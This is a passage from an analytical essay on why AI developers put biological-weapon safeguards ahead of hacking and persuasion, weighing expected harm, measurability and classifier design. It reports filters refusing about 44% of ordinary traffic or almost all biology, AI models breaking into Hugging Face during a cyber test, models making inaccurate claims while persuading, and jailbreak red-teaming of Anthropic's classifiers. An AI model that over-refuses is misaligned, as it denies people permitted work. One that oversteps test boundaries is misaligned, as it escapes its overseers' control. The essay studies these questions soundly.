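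Anthropic based these choices on commissioned research and input from forecasters, experts and other companies. It said it treated CBRN weapons and hacking differently because it saw no clear reason to expect defences against such weapons to improve enough to offset the danger, whereas the skills that help a hacker might also help a defender. This was a new argument for putting weapons first, but it still depended on a forecast of how defences would develop.

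### The precautionary decisions of 2025

The evidence became stronger in 2025. In March, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported a small controlled study in which a model gave novices some help with planning a weapon. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Biodefence experts who tested the model disagreed about how much it had improved.

Under the policy in force that May, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold, and add safeguards, unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

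This happened with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the decision precautionary, because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical background. Within a year, Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Volunteers who used Claude also wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than those who didn't, although a pilot study of only eight people in a real laboratory had found no such benefit.

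New evidence affected the timing of this decision, since Anthropic would have had no reason to apply ASL-3 if Claude's scores had stayed low. The focus on biology, however, predated that evidence. When Anthropic explained in September why it put biology first, it said that a pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims and that the materials had become cheaper and easier to get. Biosecurity writers had been making both points before chatbots existed. Anthropic also said that its own staff disagreed about how large the risk was. Because the policy had no cyber threshold, an equally large jump in hacking ability would not have triggered ASL-3 automatically.

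Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate on timing, since the decision came 22 months after he testified. But he had warned of models that could supply all the missing knowledge, while Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out significant help.

OpenAI then rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry on 17 July. In the system card, OpenAI called the decision a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI already had an equivalent High threshold for cybersecurity, so, unlike at Anthropic, a missing threshold can't explain why biology came first. The order must have depended partly on OpenAI's assessment of the model's abilities and partly on its decision about where to take precautions when the evidence was uncertain.

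Google DeepMind gave a similar warning at the start of August. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached an early-warning level for CBRN weapons, which the company sets below the actual threshold to give itself time to respond. It did not say that the model had crossed the threshold, but it too took extra precautions.

Three companies had reached a similar position in about ten weeks. Their agreement is some evidence that models really had improved, but it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the companies applied similar thresholds and both Anthropic and OpenAI used virology questions from SecureBio. All three had also decided beforehand to look for this danger. When Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published by July 2025, it found that all of them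 mentioned biological risk.

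## The case that biology comes first because the expected harm is greatest

Developers say they put biology first because a successful attack could do more damage than almost any other misuse, so even a small chance of one matters. Anthropic makes the case most fully in its February 2026 Risk Report, which lists the criteria it uses to pick a few threats for extra attention. The company picks only a few because it thinks this produces stronger safeguards than trying to analyse many risks at once, and that some of those safeguards can be reused elsewhere.

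### Anthropic's criteria

Under the first criterion, Anthropic ranks a threat high if it could do great harm and has a good chance of doing so. AI must also have a clear role in creating the danger, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or mild in the past, unless it has specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others. The less early warning it expects of a threat, the more it favours prevention over waiting to respond.

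A biological attack could do very great damage. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and had cut world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. It is much more cautious about likelihood, saying only that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially raise the chance of an attack. It sees a clear role for AI because a lack of knowledge and skill holds back would-be makers of biological weapons, and a model can supply both. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on materials, which a model can't supply. Someone planning a biological attack might also give no sign of it beforehand. Anthropic concludes that even a modest increase in the risk deserves high priority.

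The historical record is the weakest part of the case for putting biology first. Anthropic acknowledges that past biological attacks have been rare and caused limited casualties, so biology passes the historical check only through the exception for threats that AI might change. The argument therefore depends on whether a lack of knowledge is what stopped earlier attackers.

### Contagion, defences and materials

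Contagion, the core of the older biosecurity argument, also makes the possible outcomes very uneven. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and otherwise dies out. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) puts the chance that a released virus would "take off" into an epidemic at about 20%. On this estimate, most attacks would fail even after the attacker had made and released a virus, but a few would be disastrous.

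Defences against an epidemic are slow. Harvard's Belfer Center calls outbreak detection too reactive, because public health systems often identify a threat only after it has started to spread. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public. Defences meant to prevent an outbreak have gaps too. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, but according to the Belfer Center, US rules don't bind all private suppliers.

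Software companies, by contrast, can send a fix to millions of computers in days. This supports Anthropic's view that AI may help defenders more in hacking than in biology, but the difference is smaller than that speed suggests. A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 spread through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Much cybercrime is also fraud, which software updates can't fix because it works by deceiving people.

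Anthropic says materials have become easier to get, and in 2025 it called the old difficulty of getting them a "passive" form of biodefence. If that defence has weakened, lack of knowledge is a larger share of the remaining barrier, and a model that supplies the knowledge helps an attacker more. The experts Righetti interviewed were less inclined to single out one obstacle. Many described several layers of defence, none of which would stop every attempt. Removing one layer raises the risk, but by less if the others are strong.

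### A worked example

Anthropic defines expected damages as the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all of them. For a set of possible events, this is

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where p is the probability of an event in a given year and h is the harm it would do. If AI makes an event more likely but no worse, then AI's contribution is (p with AI − p without AI) × h. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. Its published case for biology is the informal kind, so a numerical comparison has to use other people's figures.

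The best-known figures for biology come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

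The difference is 1.2 percentage points a year. Multiplying that by the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. At that rate, 1,200 deaths are equivalent to a financial loss of about $10 billion.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) provide the most careful recent baseline for cybercrime in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, another GovAI report. They reviewed 27 existing estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and then built their own from victim surveys and security spending. They put the cost at about $500 billion a year: $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. An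 AI-driven increase of 2% would cost about $10 billion, the same as the biological figure.

But 100,000 deaths is the survey's minimum for an epidemic, and expected harm depends on the average death toll. Righetti uses a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an attack that causes an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table shows how much cybercrime would have to grow to match the biological harm at different average death tolls, assuming AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by either 1.2 percentage points or a more cautious 0.4.

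| Average deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year (1.2 points) | Value | Matching rise in cybercrime (1.2 points) | Matching rise in cybercrime (0.4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | $10 billion | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | $100 billion | 20% | 7% |
| 2.5 million | 30,000 | $250 billion | 50% | 17% |
| 10 million | 120,000 | $1 trillion | 200% | 67% |

The cautious figure comes from a later survey of 77 forecasters, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These forecasters also began with a median probability of 0.3%, for an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They lowered it to 0.2% after learning that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from 2025 chatbots. When the researchers then asked them to imagine a later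 trial in which chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median rose to 0.7%, 0.4 percentage points above the starting figure.

Whether biology has the greater expected harm depends on how much AI increases cybercrime, which is also unknown. In a separate survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly, and $46 billion if it progressed slowly. The figure for rapid progress is 52% higher. If the same percentage applied to the $500 billion in losses worldwide, the difference would be $260 billion a year. Biology would then come first only if the average epidemic killed more than about 2.6 million people at the higher probability, or 7.8 million at the lower one.

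The central estimates of the two harms are therefore close, which is surprising given how differently Anthropic's policy treats them. The comparison is rough, however. The cybercrime scenarios differ in AI progress of every kind, while the epidemic survey isolates the effect of particular abilities, one of which models already have. Theft also transfers money to someone else, so a stolen dollar is a somewhat smaller loss to society than a destroyed one. But the biological figures leave out economic damage. An extra 1.2% yearly chance of losing $13.8 trillion, as the world did after COVID-19, would add about $166 billion a year to the expected harm.

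#### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

Righetti arrived at similar probabilities by splitting an attack into stages. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people, and multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also do it in practice, without anyone stopping them
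- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of people it would kill

The model turns a test result into an estimate of risk. Suppose a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could also help plan a credible attack. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti estimates that expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year. Because he leaves out states, larger groups and weapons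 that don't spread, he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

His 14,000 figure is a median, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Expected harm is a mean, which the worst cases pull upwards. If the estimates followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by factors of ten, the mean would be roughly four times the median. Comparing medians may therefore understate the case for biology.

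His results agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey but don't independently confirm it, because he used that survey as one of his sources. Anthropic cites his report as the "preliminary analysis" behind its statement on likelihood. The numerical case for biology therefore rests on fewer separate judgments than the number of publications suggests.

#### How much of the harm safeguards could prevent

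A large danger is a reason to build safeguards only if they would reduce it, and the experts in the 2025 survey thought they could. They estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25%, but that it would fall to 0.4% if developers guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that reduction would save about 21,000 lives a year on average. The survey result does not include a separate figure for each measure, so it is unclear how much of the reduction would come from AI developers' safeguards. Some of the epidemics it covers would also be laboratory accidents, which misuse safeguards are not designed to prevent.

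### The record of biological attacks

The most obvious objection is that almost nobody has managed a large biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, by Righetti's account, and turned to the nerve agent sarin after several failed attempts at biological weapons. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was a US Army biodefence scientist, so a chatbot that helps novices would have made little difference to him. Rhodesia's chemical and biological warfare programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, but it had government backing. Righetti treats a deliberately caused epidemic as unprecedented.

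This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because rare events are often absent from short records. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic had been 0.3% for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would be 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%. We therefore can't use half a century without an epidemic to decide between these two probabilities, which matter most in the survey, though it does count against much higher ones.

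Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think this tendency is especially misleading for advanced AI, because analysts have not yet imagined many of its dangers. The warning is fair, but it applies to every kind of misuse. Past experience would not include an unprecedented cyberattack either, so the warning is not a reason to rank biology above hacking.

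The reasons past attackers failed or never tried matter more. Righetti reports that the most common explanation is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If that is right, AI could change the pattern. But he also finds that terrorists tend to give up. From studies of past plots and a survey, he estimates that about a third of those who put in one month of effort would last three months, and 8% would last a year. He suggests they may give up because easier weapons, such as explosives, are available. A model would then have to make the work quick enough for people who would otherwise quit, which is much harder than helping a few very determined ones.

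Motive is the least certain part of his model. In the scenario with AI help, he assumes that more people could make a virus and that the share of people without biology doctorates who would try doubles. He rates the evidence on motive as low and notes that national security agencies may have private data. So some of the predicted rise in risk comes from a guess about what people would want to do, and tests of an AI model's biology knowledge can't check that guess.

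### Frequent harm and large cyberattacks

People already commit cybercrime, so there is no need to speculate about whether anyone will attempt it. The expected-harm formula also gives no extra weight to harm that comes all at once. Ten million thefts of $10,000 count the same as one disaster costing $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues note that developers' frameworks typically focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes damage through many small ones. They calculate that a 20% increase in this damage would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach thresholds that some companies set for extra safeguards. Criminals could cause that increase just by using existing methods more efficiently.

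A developer can still defend putting catastrophes first. A society can absorb steady losses through insurance, policing and better security, but it can't undo millions of deaths, and an epidemic could overwhelm the hospitals and governments responding to it. This value judgment is reasonable, and most people probably share it, but it goes beyond the expected-harm argument because it gives deaths in a catastrophe more weight than the same number spread over many years.

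The claim that cyber harm gives more warning is also open to doubt. Individual attacks are often visible, and investigators can learn from them. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data on total damage are too incomplete to detect gradual AI-driven increases directly. Victims under-report, definitions change, and the confidence interval is $900 billion wide, so a rise of $100 billion could go undetected in the totals.

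Cyberattacks may also have a heavy tail, since one flaw in popular software can expose millions of machines at once. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study self-spreading programs that destroy or encrypt data, and estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been far worse, since WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. The worst plausible versions might have cost around $100 billion.

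As with biology, a shortage of skill seems to be the main barrier. The hardest step is developing an exploit that can spread through common software without user action, and both attacks relied on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. In a small survey, experts and superforecasters considered a future in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits and anyone could use the models freely. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey began in July 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti say its forecasts of when AI would reach that level now look conservative.

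The evidence that people would attack is stronger for computer worms than for epidemics. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it too difficult, which is good evidence that many people would do it again if they could. But an epidemic that killed 10 million people would cost about $83 trillion at $8.3 million a death, before any economic losses. That is some 800 times as much as the worst-case worm.

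The best-studied kind of infrastructure attack, a cyberattack on the power grid, does not close that gap. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded grid cyberattack. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, which perhaps only leading states can do, and the threat of retaliation restrains them. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage much easier to carry out and a more useful basis for thresholds.

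In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Participants most often expected it to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They put deliberate weaponisation by people in a lower tier. An event that kills 50 people meets the survey's definition just as a pandemic does, so this ranking is compatible with the case for biology. But it suggests that biology's lead depends on the size of the worst outcomes rather than on how soon or how often harm will occur.

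### Very small probabilities

If the imagined harm is large enough, an argument based on expected harm can rank a catastrophe above every ordinary danger, however unlikely the catastrophe is. This problem becomes serious when the calculation includes human extinction. The probabilities in the 2025 survey are not that small, since a 1.5% yearly risk amounts to a 14% chance over a decade.

The expected harm then depends heavily on whose forecast is used. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. With eight billion people at risk, the first figure implies about a million expected deaths a year and the second about ten thousand. At the dollar value per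 death used above, those are worth over $8 trillion and about $85 billion. The experts' figure would be many times the harm from all of today's cybercrime, while the superforecasters' would be equivalent to a 17% rise in cybercrime. Neither figure isolates the risk that AI adds, and nobody can check either against experience.

The disagreement is almost as wide for smaller outbreaks. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, a quarter of whom put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less before they learned the result of the laboratory trial, while another quarter put it at 1% or more. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, which suggests that experiments can settle some of the dispute.

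One way to limit the influence of extreme cases is to ignore any harm worse than COVID-19. Biology still has a strong claim to high priority under that rule, as the last row of the table shows, but so does cybercrime if AI increases it by half or more. Anthropic's criteria limit extreme cases differently, by comparing threats with history, but the company can set that comparison aside when it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic accepts that the whole sequence of events in its novel weapons category is "highly unlikely", but still ranks the threat high because it believes the damage could exceed that of almost any other threat it considers.

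These estimates also can't explain the original decision, because Anthropic put biological weapons first about two years before the earliest estimate appeared. Any weighing of expected harm at that time was probably informal.

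## The case that biology comes first because it can be measured

Developers may also give priority to biology because its risks are easier to measure. A developer that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold needs some way to tell when that has happened. On this explanation, safeguards go to harms that have a benchmark, a human expert's score to compare against and a threshold, rather than to diffuse harms such as the damage propaganda might do to an election. Choosing what to study because it is easy to measure is known as the streetlight effect, after a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

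Anthropic gave the argument some support in 2023, when it said it had concentrated on catastrophes it expected it could assess reasonably well. The best evidence is the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which formally requires a danger to be "measurable" before OpenAI tracks it.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI tracks a capability only when the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions:

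- Plausible: someone can trace a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could meet the framework's definition of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, people could not have caused the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
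- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it once it has begun.

There is a reasonable case for the "measurable" condition, since an if-then commitment means little if nobody can check whether the "if" has been met. But under this condition, a harm can be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still go untracked because nobody has a good test for it.

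OpenAI can put a capability that doesn't meet the conditions into a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons in 2025. Nuclear weapons fit the streetlight argument fairly well, because OpenAI moved them due to the limits on studying them outside a classified setting and the difficulty of building them, not because it doubted how much harm they could do.

The conditions can't explain why OpenAI originally chose biology, because it wrote them 16 months after adopting its first list, which already included biology and cybersecurity. They may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach.

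### How persuasion lost its place

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion but later dropped it. Its trial framework of December 2023 defined four levels by comparison with human persuaders. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium model matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", for which OpenAI gave no figure. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

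According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion when the company stopped rating it. Persuasion therefore had tests, a human baseline and a threshold, which is everything a harm needs under the streetlight argument, yet OpenAI dropped it and did not even make it a research category.

OpenAI's explanation was mostly about severity. The company wrote that the framework covers only severe harms and that the risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that its rules already ban using its products to manipulate political views, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling where content comes from. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks".

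OpenAI did not publish which of the five conditions persuasion failed, so outsiders have had to guess. It probably failed on severity, since an influence campaign rarely kills anyone directly and it would be very hard to put a dollar figure on a manipulated election. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. If measurement had been the only problem, OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

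*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. He also considered persuasion a vaguer danger than weapons or hacking. OpenAI itself came closer to this view a year later, when it set no tiers for manipulation in its governance framework.

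The critics mostly disputed OpenAI's judgment of the danger. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to some people, including children and people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried more generally that companies might drop a risk just as their models came close to posing it. The Medium rating gives her concern some support, although High was a much more demanding level.

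Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection. He accepted that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can repair later, but argued that persuasion might not be one of them, because a persuasive enough model could convince its victims that nothing needed repairing. He also objected that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name and measure, whereas in the 2023 version OpenAI had set out to look for "unknown unknowns". His point about repair is a good one for a model at the old Critical level, but nobody has measured persuasion anywhere near that strong.

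### Testing the argument in three domains

If developers had prioritized domains by how well they could be measured, they would have added safeguards first to those with the best tests. The table compares cybersecurity, biology and persuasion by what testers count as success, how soon they see it and how closely their tests can match the real task.

| Domain | What counts as success | How soon testers know | Can they test the real task? |
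|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model gains access or control it should not have | Often hours or days | Yes, on isolated copies of real software |
| Biology | Correct answers, sound plans, or laboratory work with safer substitutes | Quickly for written tests, much longer for laboratory trials | No |
| Persuasion | People's opinions move further than a control group's | Minutes, or about a month to see whether the change lasts | Partly, with volunteers in a survey |

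#### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most direct tests, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. Testers can install the same software real victims use and let a model attack it. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecurityWeek reported that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A benchmark is of little further use after a perfect score, but cybersecurity testers can move on to real programs. Astra went on to find two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers didn't know about. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real.

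Outsiders can sometimes judge a model's risk level too. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The break-in alone doesn't settle whether the models reached Critical. One route to that level requires novel attack strategies from start to finish. The other requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so even when the facts are this clear, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

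Testing the real task also has drawbacks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI paused some of its research while it built stronger isolation around its models, and it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

#### Biology

Nobody can ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps, so every biological test is a proxy. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to release. Other researchers have asked experts to grade attack plans or have watched novices do related laboratory work. These studies come closer to the real task but take longer and cost more, and none shows whether an attacker would succeed.

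OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This is true in every domain, but a cybersecurity tester who is unsure can test the model against a real target, while a biology tester can only look for a better proxy.

#### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion with randomised trials, the method medicine uses to test drugs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and most then talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

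The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version. Since the two are thought to be the same size, the difference probably came from later training. Increasing a model's training computation tenfold added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

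Hackenburg and colleagues could also see how the models persuaded people. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But under that instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. That is a large effect for one conversation, but it falls far short of persuading almost anyone of anything.

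A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared chatbots with campaign-style video. On a question about college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and a video by 13.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns. Contrary to one of the earlier results, instructions to use information reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A developer therefore can't assume that results for one model apply to the next and might need to recruit thousands of people for every release.

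Needing volunteers is a practical disadvantage for persuasion trials, because OpenAI wants automated tests that keep up with frequent releases (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A written virology exam needs no volunteers once experts have prepared it. Biology is therefore easier to measure than persuasion in the sense that its tests are easier to repeat, even though the persuasion trials come closer to the real task.

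Google DeepMind has shown that a developer can do the expensive kind of test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested one of its models on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind (2026) calls manipulation "inherently difficult" to test because the changes in thought and behaviour are subtle and vary with topic and culture, but it also has a threshold for manipulation, so it evidently doesn't consider it too hard to measure.

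However, a threshold doesn't guarantee strong refusals. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly every request. The models from the two companies without a threshold for persuasion therefore refused more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the streetlight argument were right.

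### Why measurability doesn't put biology ahead of hacking

Ease of measurement may help explain why biology outranks persuasion, because the biological tests are easier to automate. But hacking is easier to measure than biology by every comparison in the table. If ease of measurement set the order, cybersecurity should have had the first thresholds and the strictest safeguards, but both Anthropic and OpenAI activated their strictest safeguards for biology first.

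OpenAI's conditions couldn't have produced this order anyway. The "measurable" condition can exclude a capability from the list but doesn't rank those that pass, and biology and cybersecurity both passed.

Poor measurement may even be part of why developers added biological safeguards early. A good test can show that a model is still below a threshold, which gives the developer a reason to wait. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had no biological test that could do this for their newest models, so they added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI was uncertain about Astra's hacking ability for much less time, suspecting in August that it was Critical and confirming this in September. But bad tests lead to precautions only if a developer has already decided that a danger is serious enough to need ruling out. OpenAI did not apply that standard to persuasion after April 2025, so something other than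 measurement must have led developers to apply it to biology.

A defender of the streetlight explanation could reply that all these tests measure what a model can do, which is easier than measuring the harm that follows. OpenAI's condition requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A persuasion trial can be very precise and still not meet that condition, because nobody knows how many of the people who moved 10 points in a survey would vote differently. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how many people would talk politics with a chatbot for nine minutes if nobody paid them. Even if researchers could count the changed votes, they would have no agreed way to say how much harm an election result had done. The difficulty of measuring harm explains why persuasion is left out better than any difficulty in measuring the ability itself.

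The reply is a much weaker reason to rank biology above hacking. Researchers have estimated the damage from real computer worms such as NotPetya, whereas nobody has observed a deliberately caused pandemic, with or without AI. Epidemiologists can use COVID-19 to estimate roughly how much harm a pandemic does, but that estimate covers only what happens after a release. It doesn't connect a model's score on a virology test to the chance that someone will attempt an attack and succeed. A developer can still rank biology first because its worst case is so much larger, but that is the argument from expected harm, which would hold even if biology were the hardest of the three to test.

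## The case that biology comes first because filters suit it best

Developers may also have started with biology because filters work better there than in other subjects. Few people need the kind of biology that helps with a weapon, so a developer can block requests for it without inconveniencing many users. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask for much the same things, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks many defenders. A biological weapon also takes many steps to build, and an attacker who wants help with each one will keep running into the filter.

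Anthropic described its aim in similar terms in May 2025, when it first activated its strictest safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block them all. That aim is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's launch filter, which blocked almost all of biology.

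### How Anthropic makes a constitutional classifier

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it bases their training on a set of written rules, or constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. The rules list what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, they allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and they forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifier blocks too much.

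A language model without refusal training then writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, and disguise some of them as an attacker might. Anthropic adds harmless questions collected from contractors. The company can therefore build a large set of labelled examples without waiting for real attacks.

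Anthropic trains two language models on this set, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier. After each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

p(y = 1 | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far, and y = 1 means that the finished reply is harmful. Training penalizes the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the correct label. Later in training, Anthropic bases the penalty on the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. This matches how the classifier is used, since one estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

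Finally, Anthropic sets the thresholds to catch the most attacks while keeping false positives on ordinary conversations below fixed limits. To cover a new subject, Anthropic can write new rules and repeat the process, so nothing in the method is specific to biology.

### What the classifiers block and what they cost

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons blocked far too much. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website.

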